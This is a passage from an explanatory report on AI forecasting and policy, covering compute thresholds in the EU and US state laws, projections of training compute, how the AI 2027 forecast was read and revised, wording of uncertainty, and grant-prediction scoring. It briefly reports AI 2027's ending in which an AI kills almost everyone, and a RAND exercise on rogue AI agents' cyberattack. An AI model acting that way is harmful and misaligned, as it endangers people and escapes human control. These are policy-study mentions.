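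The law doesn't commit the Pentagon to any date for AGI, and the committee's findings don't trigger any action. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of 2027. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, automated researchers that outperform the best humans will probably appear between those two dates, which leaves little time to act on the report. If the expert panel's median of 2050 is right, the committee will close more than twenty years too early. A standing committee with regular reviews would suit either forecast better.

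The dates in China's main national AI plans are targets for industry and adoption. The 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a target Kendler cited when announcing the first chip rules. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks, but didn't say when it expected AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

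China's published AI targets are goals for officials, as Japan's Fifth Generation project was, but foreign governments can easily mistake them for forecasts. They don't reveal what Chinese leaders privately expect, since a government that expected AGI in 2028 might have good reason not to publish the date. Americans who argue that China is racing to AGI therefore need other evidence, such as how much computing power Chinese companies devote to training their largest models.

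## How are forecasts of AI capability built into laws and regulatory thresholds?

Congress asked the Pentagon to study the path to AGI without attaching any duties to the answer. Several other laws impose duties based on a forecast about AI, though their drafters rarely call it one. These laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer must take steps such as testing its model, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Lawmakers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

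A compute threshold in law relies on two forecasts. The first is that models trained with more computation will be more capable, and so more dangerous. The second is that few models will exceed the threshold, so regulators can keep up and smaller companies can carry on as before.

Training computation appeals to lawmakers partly because developers know it early, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the preamble to the EU's AI Act says that developers will know before they finish training if they will cross the compute threshold, because large training runs take so much planning.

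### The lines in the law

| Law | Threshold | What else matters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Officials can add models below the line, and developers can argue their way out | In force |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
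| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same revenue test | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The same revenue test, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model's actual abilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as posing a systemic risk.

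McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations to President Biden's order. No publicly known model had used that many in training when Biden signed it. The first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to be over the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

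California kept the same threshold for training compute. Its law counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

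California requires large AI developers to make forecasts of their own. They must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. The summaries are confidential, which limits what outside forecasters can learn from them.

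New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶-operation threshold with a test of whether the computation had cost more than $100 million (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Legislators then replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. Illinois adopted the same computation and revenue thresholds and became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

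The revenue test adds a third forecast, that the most dangerous models will come from companies with large sales. A start-up that had raised $10 billion but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties. A company whose sales rose from $100 million to $2 billion this year would escape them until next January. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

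### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Suppose a government sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP when the world's largest training run reaches that size. The largest run then grows 4.6-fold a year, the recent trend according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Years after the law | Largest training run (FLOP) | Share of the largest run needed to cross the line |
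|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22% |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.7% |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.5 × 10²⁸ | 0.2% |

If a mid-sized company's routine models use a hundredth as much computation as the largest model, a legal threshold fixed at the largest model's current level would cover them in about three years. It would take 3.3 years if the computation they use grows fourfold a year and 2.9 years if it grows fivefold, so the choice between these rates makes little difference.

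Training runs have already far exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, and Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 46 times the threshold. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and finds that the largest runs were still growing exponentially. If compute kept growing 4.6-fold a year after Grok-3, the largest run by August 2026 used about 450 times the EU threshold.

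### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the two main thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected how much computation the industry would use for training, divided it among models of different sizes roughly as in recent years, and varied the assumptions to get a range. Their 90% range was 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

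Epoch AI published its own projection a month later, extrapolating spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year and the number that come close to the largest. Its median was about 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment levelled off and 528 if it boomed. At a steady rate of growth, the median implies about 120 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Both projections extend similar recent trends, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that either is right.

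By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. To reach Kumar and Manning's forecast range, the count of 33 would have to grow by 38% to 89% a year. That seems easily achievable, since the count was zero until GPT-4. The 33 models came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. In late 2024 the Commission had described the developers of such models as a handful of companies (European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)).

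The number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold may be growing more slowly. Two models on the mid-2025 list had estimates above it, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, states that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today. That is closer to Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario of about 10 models by 2027 than to its median of 30.

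But a count of publicly known models is a weak check, because the leading companies no longer disclose much about training. Epoch AI had no estimate of training computation for eight of its 33 models. It rated nine estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When it inferred computation from a model's benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over the threshold, and regulators depend heavily on what the three leading companies report about their own models.

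The growing number of models above the compute thresholds matters more in Europe than in the American states. The EU's duties apply to each model above its threshold, whoever made it. The state laws place their expensive duties on large companies, so 200 models from fifteen large companies would require fifteen safety frameworks. A small developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2029 would mostly have to publish a short description and report accidents.

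### When computation stops tracking ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Algorithmic efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, a rate that Cotra's 2020 forecast badly underestimated. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, and the three-year figure is well under even the EU's threshold. None of DeepSeek's cheap and capable models, for example, is among the 33 that Epoch AI counted.

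Which way a compute threshold should move depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If they worry about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, they should lower the threshold about threefold a year, because reaching the same ability takes less compute each year. If they worry about what the newest and least understood models might do, they should raise it 4.6-fold a year to stay at the frontier. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the two thresholds would be more than 2,000-fold apart after three years, with a fixed threshold falling between them.

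Article 51 of the EU's AI Act tells the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as an example of what might make that necessary. Advances in the state of the art are a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

Three other developments weaken the link:

- **Reinforcement learning.** Companies now do a lot of training by rewarding a model for solving problems. The state laws count this computation, but outsiders struggle to measure it. Epoch AI doesn't infer the training computation of reasoning models from their test scores, because the usual relationship may not hold for them.
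- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability for far less computation. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York definition as covering distilled models, but the amended text has no such clause.
- **Computation at the time of use.** A model that thinks for longer, or runs as many agents at once, can do harder things with no extra training. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training thresholds miss this entirely.

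California's law lists what its officials should look for in a better definition. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The main alternatives do unevenly on those criteria:

| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Keeps up with the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
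| Fixed amount of computation | Yes | Only roughly | No |
| Share of the largest run so far | Only if rivals disclose theirs | Only roughly | Yes |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | With access to the model | Yes, if testers keep writing harder tests |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Mostly | Not directly |

Kumar and Manning projected the effect of setting a threshold relative to the frontier. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is a manageable number for a regulator. But a model would drop out of the law's reach once a rival had built a sufficiently larger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

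Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, but they come late and their results are disputed. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Regulators should probably use training computation to choose which models to examine closely, and tests to decide what to do next. The EU's system comes closest to this, since a developer can rebut the computation-based presumption with evidence about a model's capabilities.

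### How each law updates itself

| Law | Who can change the line | First scheduled review | Growth of the largest run from signing to review, at 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | No date in Article 51 | – |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | By January 2027 | 7-fold |
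| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's financial regulator | January 2028 | 22-fold |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's emergency agency | By January 2029 | 45-fold |

The European Commission has the quickest route to changing the threshold. It can use a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It can also add other benchmarks and indicators. But this power doesn't require the Commission to act by a given date, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵, two years after the law took effect.

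The states have the opposite arrangement, with fixed review dates but limited powers to act on the reviews. California's officials must consider every year whether the definitions still accurately describe models and developers at the frontier. Officials in New York (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) write a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. In all three states, changing the thresholds requires a new act of the legislature.

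These reviews resemble the Montreal Protocol's, but the ozone panels could wait four years between reports because the ozone layer changes slowly. At recent rates of growth, even a yearly review followed by a year of legislating would leave the threshold about 21-fold behind the frontier.

### Legislating ahead of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts backed by some 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can appear suddenly, before scientists have studied the risks. If governments act early, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may have no protection when the danger arrives.

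One proposed solution is the if-then rule, which Karnofsky and others have promoted. A government or company decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. People can agree on the rule even if they disagree about when or whether models will gain that ability.

The main benefit of passing a rule in advance, to apply only if a dangerous ability appears, is time. Suppose that once the ability exists, there is a 0.5% chance of disaster each month until safeguards apply. If a legislature started work only then and took 18 months, the total risk would be about 8.6%. If it had already passed a rule that took effect in two months, the risk would be about 1%. The rule would have imposed little burden if the ability never appeared. But a badly chosen trigger can restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones, which is why Sarma and colleagues warned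 governments against automatic responses.

The state laws contain a softer version of this approach. They let each large developer define which abilities would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need, and they penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. Legislators do not have to forecast which abilities matter, and companies can set their own triggers, as Anthropic did with its early warning threshold.

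California adopted this arrangement after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan before training and the means to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Newsom objected to the forecast behind the threshold, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

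Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as following a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 has the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but companies' duties are now mostly to publish and report. This change seems right in principle, since a rough forecast can justify asking a company for a document when it couldn't justify stopping a training run. But SB 53 dropped a good feature of SB 1047, which would have had a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027.

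There is fairly good evidence that expert advice shaped SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The final version, published in June 2025, put the most weight on transparency. Weeks later the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote SB 53 to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The law cites the report. Wiener also had a political reason to use the governor's own report, since he needed Newsom's signature. The report influenced what the law requires more than whom it covers.

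Some critics think even this goes too far. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued against SB 1047 that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the general technology, as they do with electric motors. People who share this view would rather wait for measurable harm, and they have a fair point about the forecasters' record. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, and little of what it feared came about.

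The reply to these critics is that how much evidence to require is itself a choice, and that companies hold most of the evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in a 2025 paper that governments that want evidence-based policy should begin with laws that produce evidence, such as duties to document risks and report incidents. This argument answers the critics well on disclosure, but not on costly measures, where a government still has to decide how much harm to risk while it collects the facts.

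### The federal bills of 2026

In 2026 Congress considered proposals that would replace much of this. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive system of oversight for the most advanced models. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.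 Amodei proposed his own plan in November. None of these had become law by early December.

A three-year federal override of state laws looks modest if AGI arrives around 2050, the expert panel's median forecast. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, automated AI researchers could easily arrive within those three years. The largest training run would also grow about a hundredfold in that time at the recent rate. The value of the trade depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state laws, and how soon.

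A duty of care requires each company to judge what harm is foreseeable, so Congress doesn't have to predict which models will be dangerous, as it does when it sets a threshold. A court may later decide whether the company took reasonable precautions, but only after the damage is done. Under a power to block models, an official would have to forecast a particular model's harm in advance, probably within weeks and with the company disputing the evidence.

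## How should uncertain AI forecasts be put to policymakers and executives?

Officials and executives usually see only a forecast's title, a headline or a line in a briefing, which leaves out most of the uncertainty. This happened to *AI 2027*, probably the most widely read AI forecast so far.

### How readers took *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI learns to do nearly all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

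Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the group started writing in 2024. By publication it had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story back a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The group kept 2027 because its members still thought it was the most likely year, or close to it.

The most likely year (the mode) can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

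The AI 2027 group did acknowledge that the date was uncertain, as in the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But Lifland told Filan that the title *AI 2027* made people focus on the date more than the group had expected. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was the mode and that the medians were later.

The forecast reached the White House within weeks. In May 2025 the New York Times ran a podcast interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although he told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that the date was "more like 2028". The podcast's next guest, Vice President JD Vance, said in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* that he had read the paper, which Axios' *First look* (2026) identifies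 as *AI 2027*.

Vance expected AI to make workers more productive, not replace them. He worried more about teenagers' relationships with chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue developing it.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues from Vance's answer about a pause that the scenario failed to make pausing look credible. Others replied that getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all was an achievement. Nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. But in the story, China steals the leading company's model and ends up only months behind, so a reader could easily conclude that pausing is dangerous.

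### How the revisions were reported

The forecasters have changed their dates many times, moving them both earlier and later. The table shows their median dates for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row applies a later shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
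|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that the date was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of short timelines, treated this as a withdrawal of the forecast. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argued that America had built its AI policy on a fantasy, that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed at having been misled, and that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But a median of about 2030 meant that the odds of AGI arriving this decade were close to even.

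Sacks had dismissed a rapid take-off in the August post, before the revision. He wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" but added that the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

The newspapers made a more technical mistake in January 2026, when they reported a long delay in the forecast. TechCentral.ie, for example, described a move from 2027 to the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the mode of its old forecast with the result its new model gave at median settings. It said they had also presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, although the settings were Lifland's.

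Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or new mode, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

In April the forecast dates moved earlier again. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), from a small website called AI Productivity, reported the change well by giving each forecaster's old and new medians for the same milestone. By August Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so anyone who had stopped following the forecasts after the January headlines was relying on an outdated one.

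Subtracting one median forecast date from another can give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Early in 2026, Lifland's median was 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, a difference of three years. But Lifland's median for the gap was only about 15 months, because a small chance of very long delays pushes the later date back. A briefing about how long a government will have to react should therefore include a forecast of the gap itself.

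### Words, numbers and ranges

Many forecasts reach officials in words rather than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later ran the office that produced the missile estimates, told a State Department official that this meant odds of about 65%. The official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

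According to Harvard Kennedy School, Tetlock gives the same range for "a distinct possibility", the phrase Sullivan used for the chance that transformative AI would arrive within a couple of years. The funder with two programmes would choose the slow one at 20% and the fast one at 80%, so that phrase would not help it decide. In 1976 the word "possible" similarly hid the swine flu experts' disagreement from President Ford.

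Some institutions give fixed meanings to the words they use for uncertainty. A directive requires American intelligence analysts to use set terms, as fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* explains. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has its own list.

| Term | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
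| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists attach different probabilities to the same words. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about a 60% chance of arriving by 2065, which an intelligence analyst would call "likely" and a climate scientist would call "about as likely as not". Readers also stray from the official definitions. In samples from 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers next to the words brought people's interpretations closer to the intended meanings.

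Giving a numerical range seems to do little harm to readers' trust, although loss of trust is the usual objection to admitting uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts, such as figures on migration or unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words. However, these were members of the public reading about the present, and a minister may be less patient with a forecast that ranges from 2027 to 2070.

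Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical choices about risky actions, with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to gather information first, contrary to critics' worry that numbers would make officials reckless.

When participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. An executive should therefore ask for a number, preferably from someone with training or a record of accurate forecasts.

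Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to match common verbal categories, including those that intelligence agencies use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

### Why officials ignore forecasts

Better wording can't help if nobody uses the forecast. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) reports that a team of trained forecasters beat professional analysts by 30% in a four-year tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Yet a study of this tournament and a similar project found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts.

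Laura Resnick Samotin, Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies had not adopted such methods. The main obstacles were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the methods could do.

Concern for status can discourage people from giving numerical forecasts. Tetlock points out that a prominent expert who gives a number can at best tie with other forecasters and may lose standing by being wrong. Much the same is true of a chief executive whose strategy depends on being right about AI.

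Secrecy makes it easy to dismiss outside forecasters, who don't know what the government has learned or which options it is considering. fp21 reports that people with classified access forecast world events no better than people without it, which weakens the objection that outsiders lack information. Inside information may matter more for AI, since forecasters sharply changed their predicted dates after METR reported on Anthropic's internal data. The objection that outsiders don't know the options is stronger, because they can't forecast the effect of an option they have never heard of.

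Many forecasts also don't address the questions decision-makers have. Wei Li, BlackRock's chief investment strategist, has called point forecasts for strategic horizons "basically pointless" and prefers scenarios. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said on the same Harvard panel as Tetlock that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about. A forecaster who worked in Downing Street said that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, found explanations of what was going on more useful than probabilities.

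fp21 found robust evidence that human and statistical forecasting can be accurate, but little evidence that scenario planning works, although companies increasingly use it. An accurate forecast is not necessarily useful to a decision-maker, and researchers have mostly measured accuracy.

AI forecasters may make the resistance worse. In one experiment that fp21 describes, people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

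### What governments and forecasters have tried

Spokojny sorts the ways a government could use forecasts by how closely they tie forecasts to decisions. The loosest is to publish many forecasts and hope that officials read them, which Spokojny doubts works because officials can pick the ones they agree with. A government could also use forecasts to warn of particular dangers, or ask forecasters to compare the policies it is considering with doing nothing. The comparison is the most useful of these, but it threatens officials' authority and relies on the conditional method, which is prone to confounding. The most ambitious option is to turn every factual claim in a policy proposal into a forecasting question, which Spokojny thinks would cost too much for now.

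Governments have started forecasting projects and then ended them. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned prediction market on Middle Eastern politics days after senators objected that it would let people bet on terrorism. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it.

In February 2026 the Swift Centre ran a competition for AI policy briefs suited to officials' needs. Its organiser argued that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, while most AI policy papers are long reviews of technical risk. The centre gave entrants forecasts on five subjects, including AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons, and a four-page template like the briefs ministers receive. Entrants had to set out options for a named political leader and recommend one.

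The centre received 29 briefs. Those it singled out included one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and another on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. Judges with experience in government, defence and energy graded the briefs, and the organiser planned to take the best to officials. The grades measure the quality of the briefs, which is easier to assess than whether any minister used them.

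In tabletop exercises, officials work through a scenario and decide what they would do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior officials, had to respond to the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. In another exercise, which RAND modelled on a committee of the National Security Council, the players faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and found that they first needed to establish who or what was behind it.

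A government can use an exercise to work on the problem of an attack without knowing when one might come. But the players can't learn from the exercise how likely its scenario is, so they still need a forecast to decide how much to spend.

### A model briefing

The sample below is for a minister deciding in August 2026 whether to fund inspectors at AI companies. The decision and the hiring dates are invented, but the forecast comes from Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project and appears in the August update by Lifland and colleagues.

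> The department must decide whether to start recruiting a permanent team of AI inspectors now, so that it is ready in January 2029, or wait for next year's budget, which would delay it to January 2030. Halstead gives an "Automated Coder" a 50% chance of existing by January 2029, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two colleagues put the 50% point at November 2027 and January 2030. The main uncertainty is how fast AI is speeding up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work twice as fast with AI, and that an Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast. Getting there will take about 21 months if the added speed doubles every five months, or about 42 if it doubles every ten.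 Waiting a year to recruit raises the chance that the Automated Coder arrives before the permanent inspectors from 50% to 60%. The department should therefore start recruiting now and, because the chance is 50% even then, also hire outside testers on contract this autumn.

The briefing leaves out the expert panel's median of 2050 because that date is for a different milestone. The minister can also use the briefing to work out how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that starting a year early costs an extra $10 million, and that having inspectors in place when the Automated Coder arrives is worth $150 million. Starting now is then better if the chance of arrival during 2029 is above about 7%, and it is 10% in Halstead's figures.

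The AI Futures Project's November forecast made automated researchers likely during 2027. If that forecast is right, a permanent team would probably be ready too late whether recruitment started now or next year, and only the contract testers could be ready in time.

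## Are forecasts recorded with grants and policies, and checked afterwards?

A minister who pays for AI inspectors is predicting that the department will be able to hire them, that companies will let them in, and that they will learn something useful. If nobody writes these predictions down, people will later tend to remember having expected whatever happened. A few funders and public bodies write down predictions like these and check them afterwards.

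### Keeping and scoring a record

The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the expected result into a question that a stranger could answer. "The inspectors will have good access" is too vague. "At least three companies will let inspectors test a model before its release" is not.
2. Add a date, a probability and the name of the person who will decide whether it happened, preferably someone who doesn't work on the programme.
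3. Store the prediction before making the decision, somewhere nobody can edit it.
4. When the date comes, mark the prediction true or false and score it.
5. Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as saying 50% every time or using the success rate of similar projects.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

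Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a foundation's staff make three predictions about a grant to a group that tests AI models. The last two columns give the success rate of similar grants and the score someone would get by using that rate as their forecast.

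| Prediction | Staff's probability | Happened? | Staff's score | Past success rate | Score from past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group tests three leading models by the end of 2027 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A company gives it an unreleased model by mid-2027 | 70% | No | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A government cites its tests in official guidance by the end of 2028 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
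| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.07 |

The staff did better than guessing 50% each time would have, but much worse than the past success rates. If a company had provided the unreleased model, the staff would have done better than the past rates, averaging 0.05 against 0.14. Three predictions are far too few to show which forecasts are better.

### What two funders found

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, includes an optional table for predictions in its internal grant write-ups. A sample entry in Prieto's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) gives an 80% chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdocs by 1 July 2022. After approving a grant, the foundation logs the predictions in a database.

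Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of these as true or false and 115 as "not assessed", and had not yet dealt with the other 487. So 45% of those due had not been marked true or false.

The scored predictions were fairly well calibrated, except for the eight made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time. Eight is a small sample, but if five came true, a well-calibrated forecaster who gave each a 95% chance would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

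The foundation's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217, about 13% better than always saying 50%. Untrained volunteers in Tetlock's forecasting tournament scored 0.21, though on different questions. The staff were good at knowing how unsure they were, but not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto reports a colleague's guess that this is because telling which events will happen takes research, while staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes.

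Even the 13% advantage over guessing is uncertain, because of the 487 overdue predictions. An average score of 0.30 on those would cancel it out. But many belonged to grants that the foundation might renew, so they could equally have been better than average. The figures also cover causes from hen welfare to vaccines, so they are only indirect evidence about AI grants.

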